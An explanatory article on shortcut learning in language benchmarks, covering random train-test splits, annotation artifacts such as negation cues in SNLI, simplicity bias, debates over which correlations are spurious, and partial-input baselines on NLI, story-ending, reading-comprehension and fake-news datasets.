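# Shortcut learning in benchmarks with identically distributed training and test data, and the case for zero-shot testing

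## How benchmarks with a random split work, and what a shortcut is

In language model research, a benchmark is a fixed set of texts or questions with known correct answers, used to measure and compare systems. Each benchmark is meant to test some ability, such as answering questions about a passage or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The score is usually the share of items a system gets right, and researchers treat it as a measure of that ability. This is valid only if the system uses the ability to get the right answers. Between about 2018 and 2021, researchers built and used most benchmarks in ways that gave systems plenty of opportunity to answer correctly without it.

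### The standard procedure

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, describes and criticizes the usual procedure of the time. The procedure begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict words in a very large amount of general text. BERT, a model from Google, is the standard example. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, picked 15 percent of the word pieces at random, and trained the network to predict them from the words on either side. This stage needs no human labeling because the words to be predicted are already in the text.

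Separately, the makers of a benchmark collect one dataset of labelled examples, often by paying crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online. They divide it at random into a training set and a test set, and many put aside a third portion, the development set, for choosing technical settings. Because chance alone decides where an item goes, both parts follow the same statistical distribution. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this condition as

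P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y),

where X is the input and Y the label. The usual name for it is "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.

The next stage is fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training on the benchmark's training set. Devlin and colleagues added a single new layer to BERT, which turns the network's internal summary of an input into one score for each possible label. They then adjusted all the weights, old and new, to raise the probability of the correct label. For MultiNLI, a dataset in which a system has to judge how two sentences relate, they went through 392,000 training examples three times. Fine-tuning for any of their tasks took at most an hour on one of Google's specialized processors. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model is tested by having it label the held-out items. The larger version of BERT labeled 86.7 percent of MultiNLI's held-out items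 correctly, 4.6 points more than the best earlier system.

Scores rose quickly under this setup. Linzen reports that T5, a later Google model, scored 88.9 percent on SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages results over several tasks. BERT had scored more than 20 points lower a few months before, and untrained human annotators scored 89.8 percent.

### One premise, three hypotheses, and the word "not"

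MultiNLI tests natural language inference (NLI), in which a system receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) give an example from SNLI, the Stanford corpus for this task, with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

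| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment | One woman and two men make three |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral | Her reasons could be anything |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction | Selling means taking money |

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gathered 570,152 such pairs from about 2,500 crowdworkers for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and had to write three new captions: one certainly true of the picture, one possibly true and one certainly false. The instructions gave the example "Two dogs are running through a field", for which a worker could write that there are animals outdoors (true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick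 (possible), or that the pets are sitting on a couch (false). The labels are mostly good. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers each added a label, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98 percent of these pairs.

People who have many captions to write often produce a false one by negating the true one, because that is the easiest way. In Linzen's example, a worker sees "the man is sleeping" and writes "the man is not sleeping". A worker writing a true caption has much less reason to use "not". Over thousands of captions, the word therefore becomes associated with the label "contradiction", and a model can use it to predict the label without comparing the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that never received the premise, and it did far better than chance. The rule "not means contradiction" is invalid, because "the man is awake" entails "the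 man is not sleeping". A model that follows the rule gets this pair wrong.

A random split puts the habit into both the training set and the test set. Suppose that 1,000 hypotheses in a dataset contain "not", that 800 of these are contradictions, and that a tenth of the dataset goes into the test set. The test set will then hold about 100 hypotheses with "not", of which about 80 are contradictions. A model that learned from the other 900 to label any hypothesis with "not" a contradiction will get about 80 percent of these test items right, whereas random guessing among three labels would get about 33 percent. Bowman and colleagues kept each photograph's caption within a single part of SNLI, so that no test caption appeared in the training data. This does not guard against writing habits, because the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for every part under the same instructions.

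"Not" is only one of many cues. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers often made a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose ("to help provide for her family") and an entailed one by replacing a specific word with a general one. Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the worked example in their instructions, which contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Each cue is fairly rare. Of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI, none occurs in more than 3.2 percent of the contradicting hypotheses; in MultiNLI the highest figure is 7.6 percent. A model that gains a lot from such cues must be combining many of them, so deleting one word would achieve little.

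### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and annotation artifacts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A decision rule here is any way of getting from an input to an answer. The paper gives the example of a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned only their positions.

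They sort decision rules by how far each one gets:

- Some rules fail already on the training data. "Say star whenever there is a white pixel" is one, since both kinds of picture contain white pixels.
- Overfitting rules work on the training items but not on new items from the same distribution.
- Shortcuts work on both, and fail on data that differ systematically from the training data (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., data).
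- The intended solution works on all of these.

At least three rules pass the i.i.d. test in the toy example: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. The training pictures don't show that shape is the right rule. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the makers of the test wanted to measure.

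"Spurious correlation" and "annotation artifact" describe the data, while "shortcut" describes how a model uses the data. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the answer that holds in the dataset but isn't part of the intended task. An annotation artifact is a spurious correlation that people introduced by how they wrote or labelled the items, such as the workers' use of "not". Data full of artifacts make shortcuts possible, but it takes a separate experiment to find out whether a particular model uses them.

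Researchers disagree about which features count as spurious. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, defines a spurious feature as one that happens to be present in all the examples shown, but not in all examples of the task. Geirhos and colleagues also count real regularities. Cows do mostly stand on grass, but an image classifier that relies on the grass will miss a cow on a beach. The distinction is even harder to make in NLI. The word "animal" in a hypothesis is a cue for entailment partly because workers liked the word, but also because a dog really is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing such examples could keep a model from learning a genuine inference.

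### Why a shortcut is different from memorizing

The held-out test set is meant to detect overfitting, and it does this well. Bowman and colleagues trained a fairly simple classifier on SNLI that looked mainly at words and pairs of words. It labelled 99.7 percent of the training pairs correctly, but only 78.2 percent of the test pairs. The training accuracy alone would have suggested that the task was solved. Most of the 21.5-point gap comes from things the classifier learned about the training pairs that did not apply to other pairs.

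The 78.2 percent is a better measure, but it still includes the effect of shortcuts. The classifier's features included a marker for every word and every two-word sequence in the hypothesis alone, so it could learn that "nobody" is associated with contradiction. The same association holds in the test pairs, so any accuracy the classifier gained this way counts fully toward the test score.

### Zero-shot and few-shot testing

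A researcher can also test a model without fine-tuning it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and their terms are now standard. In zero-shot testing, the prompt (the text the model receives) contains an instruction in ordinary language and the item to solve. Few-shot testing adds some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, and one-shot testing adds exactly one. The model's weights stay the same in all three. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent zero-shot, 68.0 percent one-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot.

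For a while, researchers used "zero-shot" and related terms in different ways. Brown and colleagues note that some had used "zero-shot transfer" whenever the model's weights did not change, even if the prompt contained solved examples. *Life after BERT* (2022), a comparison of pretrained models, used "multi-shot" for evaluations in which the model trains on a task's training set. In the strict sense, zero-shot means that the model has not trained on the task's dataset and is given no solved examples.

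The difference between zero and a few examples matters for shortcuts, because even a few examples can contain a spurious correlation. *Inverse Scaling* describes a task about bets. In every solved example, bets with a good expected value had turned out well and bets with a bad one had turned out badly, so a model could judge by the outcome and ignore the odds. On test items where the outcome didn't match the expected value, small models answered roughly at random, while larger ones applied the pattern from the prompt and were consistently wrong.

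### Two meanings of "probing"

Researchers often call zero-shot testing "zero-shot probing", but "probing" has two different uses. One is questioning a model directly. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns facts into sentences with a blank and records how highly a model ranks the correct word against all the others in a fixed vocabulary. *Entities as Experts* (2020) calls LAMA a zero-shot probing task because it involves no training on the task. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) similarly tests everyday reasoning, for example by checking whether a model ranks "large" or "small" higher in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the trophy is too *blank*."

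In the other use, the term means a probing classifier, a small model that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. Belinkov (2021) describes the general method in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers feed texts x into the larger model and record its internal representation f_l(x) at some layer l. They then train a separate classifier g to predict a property z from f_l(x), such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If g does well, the layer contains information about z.

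This method brings back a labelled training set, and doubts come back with it. Belinkov reports that classifiers can extract a good deal even from randomized networks, and that a complex one may simply memorize its training labels. One remedy is to train the classifier a second time on random labels and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Even a selective classifier shows only that the model contains the information. In some experiments that Belinkov reviews, researchers erased a property that a classifier had easily found, and the model's predictions barely got worse. Probing classifiers are still among the most common tools for studying the inner workings of models, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Below, "probing" means direct questioning, except in the term "probing classifier".

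### From fine-tuning to prompting

Most tests of current language models work by prompting. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining models, describes it as common practice to test factual knowledge and commonsense reasoning by asking a model questions without further fine-tuning. Older datasets are also reused this way. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluated large language models on the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI.

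Some models are still trained on data from a benchmark's own distribution. Fine-tuning remains a common way to use smaller models, which is why the survey by Du and colleagues deals mainly with models of under a billion parameters. Developers of large models can also include a benchmark's training set in the general training data, so a model may already have learned from thousands of solved examples even if the prompt contains none.

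## Why a test set from the same distribution cannot reveal a shortcut

The random split limits what a benchmark score can show. Let P(X, Y) be the distribution from which both the training and test items are drawn, and let f be any rule that maps an input to a label. The expected accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for an item drawn from P.

Suppose that f uses only a cue S, such as the presence of a certain word. How often S occurs with each label is a property of P, and P is the same for both parts of the dataset. The rule therefore has the same expected accuracy on the test items as on the training items. A larger test set doesn't help. The chance error of an accuracy a, measured on n items, is about

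√(a(1 − a)/n),

so more items give a more exact estimate of a, but no information about how the model arrives at its answers.

Let g be the intended rule, and let ε be the share of P on which f and g give different answers. Their expected accuracies can't differ by more than ε, and a test set of n items holds about nε items on which the answers differ. If ε = 0.001, that is about one item in a test of 1,000. If ε = 0, no sample from P contains such an item, however large. This is true of the stars and moons dataset of Geirhos and colleagues, where position and shape give the same answer for every picture.

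In one anecdote, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, but they seemed to be using subtle differences in color, which rats see poorly. More runs in the same maze would only have reinforced that impression. The rats' apparent skill at telling the colors apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

### A cue that is worth 68 percent

Rules that disagree on many items can still have the same score. For example, a test set might have 1,000 items, of which 500 are contradictions, and a cue word might occur in 240 of the contradictions and 60 of the other items. One rule is to answer "contradiction" if the word is present and "not a contradiction" otherwise. The table compares this test set with one in which the word is equally common in both classes.

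| Test set | Contradictions with the word | Other items with the word | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 240 + 440 = 680 (68%) |
| Balanced | 150 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 150 + 350 = 500 (50%) |

The word occurs in 300 items both times, and only its link with the label has changed. On training items from the original source, the rule would also be right about 68 percent of the time. Increasing the test set from 1,000 to 100,000 items would reduce the chance error from about 1.5 points to 0.15, but the score would still be about 68 percent.

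Another system might understand 36 percent of the items and toss a coin for the rest. On average it would get 360 + 320 = 680 items right, the same as the cue rule. On the balanced items it would still get about 680, while the cue rule would drop to 500.

A researcher who suspects the word of being a shortcut can also tell the two systems apart by splitting the original test set according to whether the cue gives the right label. The cue rule mislabels 320 items: 260 contradictions that lack the word and 60 other items that contain it. The system with partial understanding gets about 68 percent of these right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) lists such stratified evaluations among the stress tests that can reveal what an overall score hides. This method works only if somebody has thought of the cue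 and the dataset contains enough exceptions to it, and if ε is zero, there are none.

### When several rules score equally well

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same expected error on P. A procedure that chooses and checks models only by this error can't reliably pick one that works as intended, even if one of the models with the lowest error does.

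The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. A standard model of infection has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. In the early weeks, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of 4 days gives a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 10 days. D'Amour and colleagues fitted two pairs of values that matched the early cases equally well but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

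D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together, so a researcher who wants to predict a trait has to choose, somewhat arbitrarily, which variant will represent each group. Using UK Biobank data, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants. All 1,000 did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance on non-British participants varied widely. The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135, so the i.i.d. score was of little use for choosing a predictor that would work on non-British participants. In neural networks, a different random seed can be enough to produce such differences.

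Sometimes the cue predicts the label better than the intended rule does. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. If so, the most accurate model on this data has to use the ink, and choosing the model with the highest score selects for the shortcut.

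Natural language inference is mostly different. A careful reader can recover nearly all the labels from the two sentences, so a model that had fully mastered the task would gain little from the word "not". But if a model has mastered only part of the task, it can raise its score by using the word on the items it can't otherwise solve.

### How annotators create the correlation, and how to detect it

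Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from a strong assumption about language: no single word should give any information about the label. For a task with two labels this means

p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every word x_i.

They call a task that meets the condition a competency problem. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader knows it also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences and wouldn't judge a review by this word alone.

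Real datasets depart from the condition because of how people write. Gardner and colleagues model this with an imaginary writer who draws items from an unbiased supply. Whenever a certain word appears with the less favored label, the writer discards the item with probability r and draws again. Of the items that contain the word, half have the favored label, and the writer keeps them all. The other half survive at a rate of 1 − r. The favored label's share among the items with the word is then

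0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

In the worked example, 240 of the 300 items with the cue word are contradictions, a share of 0.8. This corresponds to r = 0.75, as if the writers had thrown away three out of every four non-contradictions containing the word. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model reasonably approximates the data writers produce, not that writers really work this way.

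Collecting more items in the same way reduces the random variation around 0.8 but doesn't change the 0.8, because r doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Hiring more annotators reduces the effect of personal habits, which tend to cancel out, but not the effect of habits that all the annotators share, for instance because they read the same instructions.

To find affected words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test. If p̂ is the observed share of a label among the n occurrences of a word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, then

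z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

For the cue word, the observed share is about 10.4 standard errors above the expected share ((0.8 − 0.5)/√(0.25/300)), which practically never happens by chance.

SNLI has three labels, so its p₀ is 1/3. It also has about 28,000 different words, some of which will score high by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. In a task with two labels, a word that occurs in only 30 items, 24 of them contradictions, would miss this threshold because its z is 3.3, even though its share is also 0.8. A word that occurs 10,000 times would reach the threshold with a share of just 0.525.

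The test thus detects very common words that occur only slightly more often with one label, which a ranking by strength of association would miss. In SNLI, the words "for" and "to" have the highest z values for the neutral label, which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to make a hypothesis neutral. The word "there" has the highest value for entailment. A high z is strong evidence that a correlation exists, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model could gain from it.

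### Why training tends to favor the cue

If the cue and the intended rule both fit the training data, a model could learn either, but neural networks tend to learn the simpler one. This is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on artificial datasets in which one simple feature and several complex ones all predict the label. The trained networks separated the classes no better than chance when the simple feature was scrambled, but still separated them perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled.

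Another dataset from the same work joins handwritten digits to photographs, always a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half of the image is enough to tell the classes apart, but the networks used only the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that making the networks larger or combining several of them did not change this. It also reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs, which suggests that networks can learn the harder feature even if they don't in ordinary training.

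The features in these datasets are obvious, which is rarely true of real data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of the bias and rigorously shows that networks with one hidden layer have it.

Part of the explanation is how models are trained. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training items. With the usual measures of error, the steps get smaller as the model improves. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), if the model has given weight to a strong cue early on, later steps may eventually remove that weight, but this takes exponentially long.

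*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives an exact condition for a simple linear model. The input has two parts, an intended feature of strength β_c, which always matches the label, and a cue of strength β_s, which matches it with probability α. The cue dominates learning if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

A cue that is right 80 percent of the time must therefore be more than 1.67 times as strong as the intended feature, while a cue that is always right only has to be stronger. Strength here means the size of the signal in the input. In language, a single word is probably a much stronger signal than the relation between two sentences, although this doesn't follow from the model.

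Simplicity bias can also reduce reliance on a cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares training methods on images of digits with an added pixel that gives away the label. When the pixel was faint, models trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit than models trained with Muon, a newer method. When the pixel was bright, the gradient descent models relied mainly on the pixel, while the Muon models learned both features at once.

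Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a network should switch from a simple cue to a more complex rule. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of using a rule p on N items is

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A cue has a small L but a larger D. Setting the two costs equal gives the number of items at which the intended rule becomes the cheaper one:

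N = (L_intended − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_intended).

If the cue takes 1,000 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 10,000, and encoding each label takes 0.3 more bits with the cue, the switch comes at 30,000 items. If both rules predict the labels equally well, the difference in bits per label is zero and the switch never comes. The two rules would also score equally well on a test set drawn from P, so more training or test data from P would not help.

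Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, where the digit's color also hinted at the answer. Across experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data was not always better. In some experiments, the images also carried complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did. The networks relied on the digit at medium dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had enough data to learn them.

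The theory also suggests that pretraining could help, because a model that already knows a lot about language needs fewer extra bits to describe the intended rule. Marty and colleagues didn't test this implication. Their calculations assume that each candidate rule uses separate features, whereas a sentence usually contains many weak cues that overlap with its meaning. Most of the other evidence for simplicity bias also comes from images and artificial data, so shortcut learning in language models is likely, but this evidence doesn't show how strong it is.

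### Which correlations count as spurious

Gardner and colleagues define "spurious" broadly enough to cover every correlation between a single word and a label. They accept that the link between "amazing" and positive reviews is real, and that a company sorting reviews would benefit from using it, but they object to using it in a test of whether a machine understands language.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose that 40 percent of the reviews in a dataset praise pizza, 40 percent criticize sushi, 10 percent criticize pizza and 10 percent praise sushi. Then 80 percent of the reviews that mention "pizza" are positive, and the same may be true of "delicious". But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review leaves its sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it. Another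 group of reviewers might well prefer sushi, but it is hard to imagine one that uses "delicious" as a criticism.

The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word would not change the correct label. Eisenstein shows that this is different from the word being uninformative. "Pizza" is informative although the label is invariant to it. A word can also be uninformative although the label depends on it. This happens in a dataset with equal numbers of four reviews: "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", which are positive, and "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious", which are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so the dataset satisfies Gardner's condition, but swapping "is" with "isn't", or "delicious" with "disappointing", reverses the sentiment.

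Such a perfect balance is very unlikely in natural text. Even Eisenstein's tiny grammar needs three balances to hold at once, and a larger grammar would need many more. Nearly every word will therefore be correlated with some label. Eisenstein concludes that a word must be correlated with a label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that not every correlated word is spurious, and that we need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are a threat.

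Gardner and colleagues make an exception of this kind themselves. When they applied their test to the task of deciding whether a phrase attaches to a verb or a noun, "have" followed by "of" stood out. They didn't count it as an artifact because "of" almost never attaches to "have" in modern English, which they couldn't have learned from the z-statistic.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make two objections to the broad definition in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. First, if single words are suspect because context can reverse their meaning, so are pairs of words, since "very good" is positive but "not very good" isn't. Second, some correlations are useful defaults. A person asked who the president of the United States is will name the current one, although the answer would be different if the conversation were about 2019 or a television series. Removing all such correlations from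 a dataset would leave a model little to learn from.

The word "not" is a hard case in natural language inference. It can turn an entailment into a contradiction, so the label isn't invariant to it, and Eisenstein admits that neither criterion distinguishes it from ordinary content words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) finds that spurious features in language tasks usually have some real bearing on the label. The case against "not" depends on where the data came from. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced datasets but not in text written under more natural conditions. This is the kind of outside knowledge Eisenstein has in mind, and no analysis of SNLI alone could supply it.

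Measuring how much of a dataset lies beyond its shortcuts also requires knowing what the shortcuts are. In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) take the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing only the shortcut features and subtract the uncertainty that remains after seeing the whole text. In the worked example, uncertainty about the label falls from 1 bit to about 0.88 bits once the cue is known. If the full text settles the label, the intended ability has to supply the remaining 0.88 bits. However, any shortcut the researchers fail to list beforehand counts as part of the task.

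### From available cues to cues that models use

None of these arguments shows that a particular model uses a shortcut, since the same score is also compatible with the intended ability.

Gardner and colleagues tested ALBERT, a relative of BERT, after it had been fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave the model one word at a time, with no other text in the premise or hypothesis. The model assigned the label a higher probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by an average of 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a similar model fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. ALBERT had therefore learned from SNLI to associate single words with labels. However, these one-word inputs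 are unlike normal SNLI examples, and Gardner and colleagues caution that the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

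## Experiments that remove part of the input

To look for usable cues in a dataset without guessing what they are, a researcher can train a model on only part of each item, too little to solve the task as intended, and then test it on the same part of the held-out items. If this partial-input baseline does better than chance, that part of the item contains information about the answer.

Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives an example of why the hypothesis alone should not be enough in natural language inference. The hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool" follows from a premise about two boys swimming in the pool, contradicts one about two women swimming there, and is neither entailed nor contradicted by one about two girls playing basketball. A model that sees only the hypothesis therefore has no proper basis for choosing a label.

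Chance here means the score from always giving the most common label, which can be well above 50 percent in an unbalanced dataset. Comparing the partial-input model with one that receives the whole item is also useful. If their scores are close, the benchmark gives little evidence that the full model needs the missing part.

### Natural language inference from the hypothesis alone

Three papers from 2018 ran this test on SNLI, each with a different classifier. Tsuchiya's was the simplest, a Naive Bayes model that treats a hypothesis as an unordered collection of words x₁ to xₙ and picks the label y with the highest value of

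P(y) · P(x₁ | y) · P(x₂ | y) · … · P(xₙ | y).

All these probabilities come from counting words in the training hypotheses. The model labelled 63.3 percent of the test items correctly, against 34.3 percent for always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used a classifier that also uses pairs of neighboring words and got 67.0 percent. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a neural network that processes the words in order, which raised the score only to 69.0 percent. Counting single words was therefore enough to get most of these classifiers' gain over always giving the most common label.

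Gururangan's classifier was less accurate on MultiNLI, whose premises come from several genres. It scored 53.9 percent on items from the same genres as the training data and 52.3 percent on items from other genres, where chance was about 35 percent. The cues carried over almost completely to new genres, presumably because the workers wrote all the hypotheses under the same kind of instructions.

These classifiers predate BERT, so their scores are a minimum for how much can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. Researchers still use the test. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds its hypothesis-only baseline from ELECTRA, a pretrained network similar to BERT.

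Poliak and colleagues looked for the words responsible by calculating how often each word appeared with each label. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that they counted in SNLI were in contradictions, as were 88 percent of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". "Because" was in a neutral hypothesis 83 percent of the time, and "instrument" was in an entailed one 90 percent of the time. Three of the ten words they list for contradiction are forms of "sleep". The captions mostly describe people doing things, so a worker could contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person was asleep. "Cat" is also on the list, which Gururangan and colleagues attribute to the many photographs of dogs.

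Hypothesis length is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. An easy way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete a detail from the caption, which makes it shorter. Neutral hypotheses are longer when they add a detail to the caption.

Poliak and colleagues also tested nine other datasets, and the results show how much their model's accuracy depends on where the hypotheses come from. On six of the ten datasets, the model did better than always guessing the most common label. The table gives accuracies for six of the datasets, in percent.

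| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best full-input model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| SPR | Templates such as "X was sentient" | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
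| DPR | Premises with the pronoun filled in | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

SNLI has by far the largest gain. SICK is a good comparison because its sentences are also based on photo captions and have a similar length and vocabulary. Tsuchiya found no gain on SICK either, and suggests that the difference may come from how people wrote SNLI's hypotheses. This fits the explanation based on writing habits, although a comparison of two datasets can't rule out other causes.

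The gain on FN+ has a different source, probably the model's ability to recognize odd grammar. The dataset was made by replacing words in sentences and asking whether the meaning survived. Bad replacements often produce bad English, such as "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 sentences by hand. Of those their model had correctly labelled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

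On SPR, the hypothesis-only model did better than the best published model with access to the premise, but this success may not be an artifact. The model correctly judged that experts were sentient and that a campaign was not, which anybody could do without reading the premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as real background knowledge about words, but not as the inference from premise to hypothesis that the dataset is supposed to test. A high partial-input score therefore shows that the missing part was often unnecessary, but finding out why requires examining the items.

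### Story endings and reading comprehension

The Story Cloze task, which tests commonsense understanding, gives a model the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. In the right ending she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one John is happy about the rejection.

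The task's designers had the same worker write both endings for a story, so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer, and required both endings to sound sensible on their own. They also tried nine simple baselines, all of which scored at about chance.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, nevertheless solved most of the items without using the stories. Their linear classifier used the length of the ending, short sequences of words and sequences of four characters. To focus it on style, they replaced the rarer nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech. They trained it on the development set because the official training set contains no wrong endings. Given both endings, it picked the right one 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 74.7 percent for the best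 earlier system. In *Pay Attention to the Ending*, Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017) reached 72.5 percent with a neural network that used only the endings.

The wrong endings were slightly shorter on average (8.47 words against 8.75), contained fewer pronouns and used more negative words such as "hates". Having one person write both endings did not prevent these differences, since people write differently when they have to invent an ending that doesn't fit.

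Schwartz and colleagues also trained a language model on about 100,000 complete stories and had it compare the endings by

p(ending | story) / p(ending),

which is high if the story makes the ending more likely than it would be by itself. This method uses the story and got 67.7 percent, less than the style classifier. Combining the two gave 75.2 percent, a new record at the time. A reader of the leaderboard could easily have taken this for progress in understanding stories, although the context added only 2.8 points to what style alone achieved.

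Reading comprehension tasks have two inputs, a passage and a question. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed each in turn. On 14 of the 20 artificial question-answering tasks in bAbI, models given only the passage still got more than half of the answers right, and sometimes did as well as the full model. The Children's Book Test provides 20 sentences of a story as context for filling in a missing word, but models did about as well with only the last of the 20. The problem was less severe on SQuAD and a dataset of CNN news articles.

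Researchers have since applied the idea to incomplete Winograd sentences, to visual questions without the image, and to multiple-choice items without the question.

### Two fake-news audits from 2026

The check still finds serious faults in datasets that people use. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular corpus of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles, known as ISOT. The real articles all come from the Reuters news agency, and the fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers often reach an F1 above 0.98 on it. F1 combines precision P (the share of articles labelled fake that are fake) and recall R (the share of fake articles that the model finds):

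F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Verma trained a classifier on the subject field alone and got an F1 of 1.000, because the real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while the fake ones have six others, such as "left-news". Training on headlines alone gave an F1 of 0.9265.

Removing the obvious leaks made little difference. Verma deleted the subject field, the name Reuters (which appears in 99.2 percent of the real articles) and thousands of duplicates, and the F1 of a simple word-based classifier fell from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Removing the thousand most predictive words as well lowered it only to 0.9263. The classifier could still use differences in style between a news agency and a group of websites, such as the agency's weekday names and the websites' image credits.

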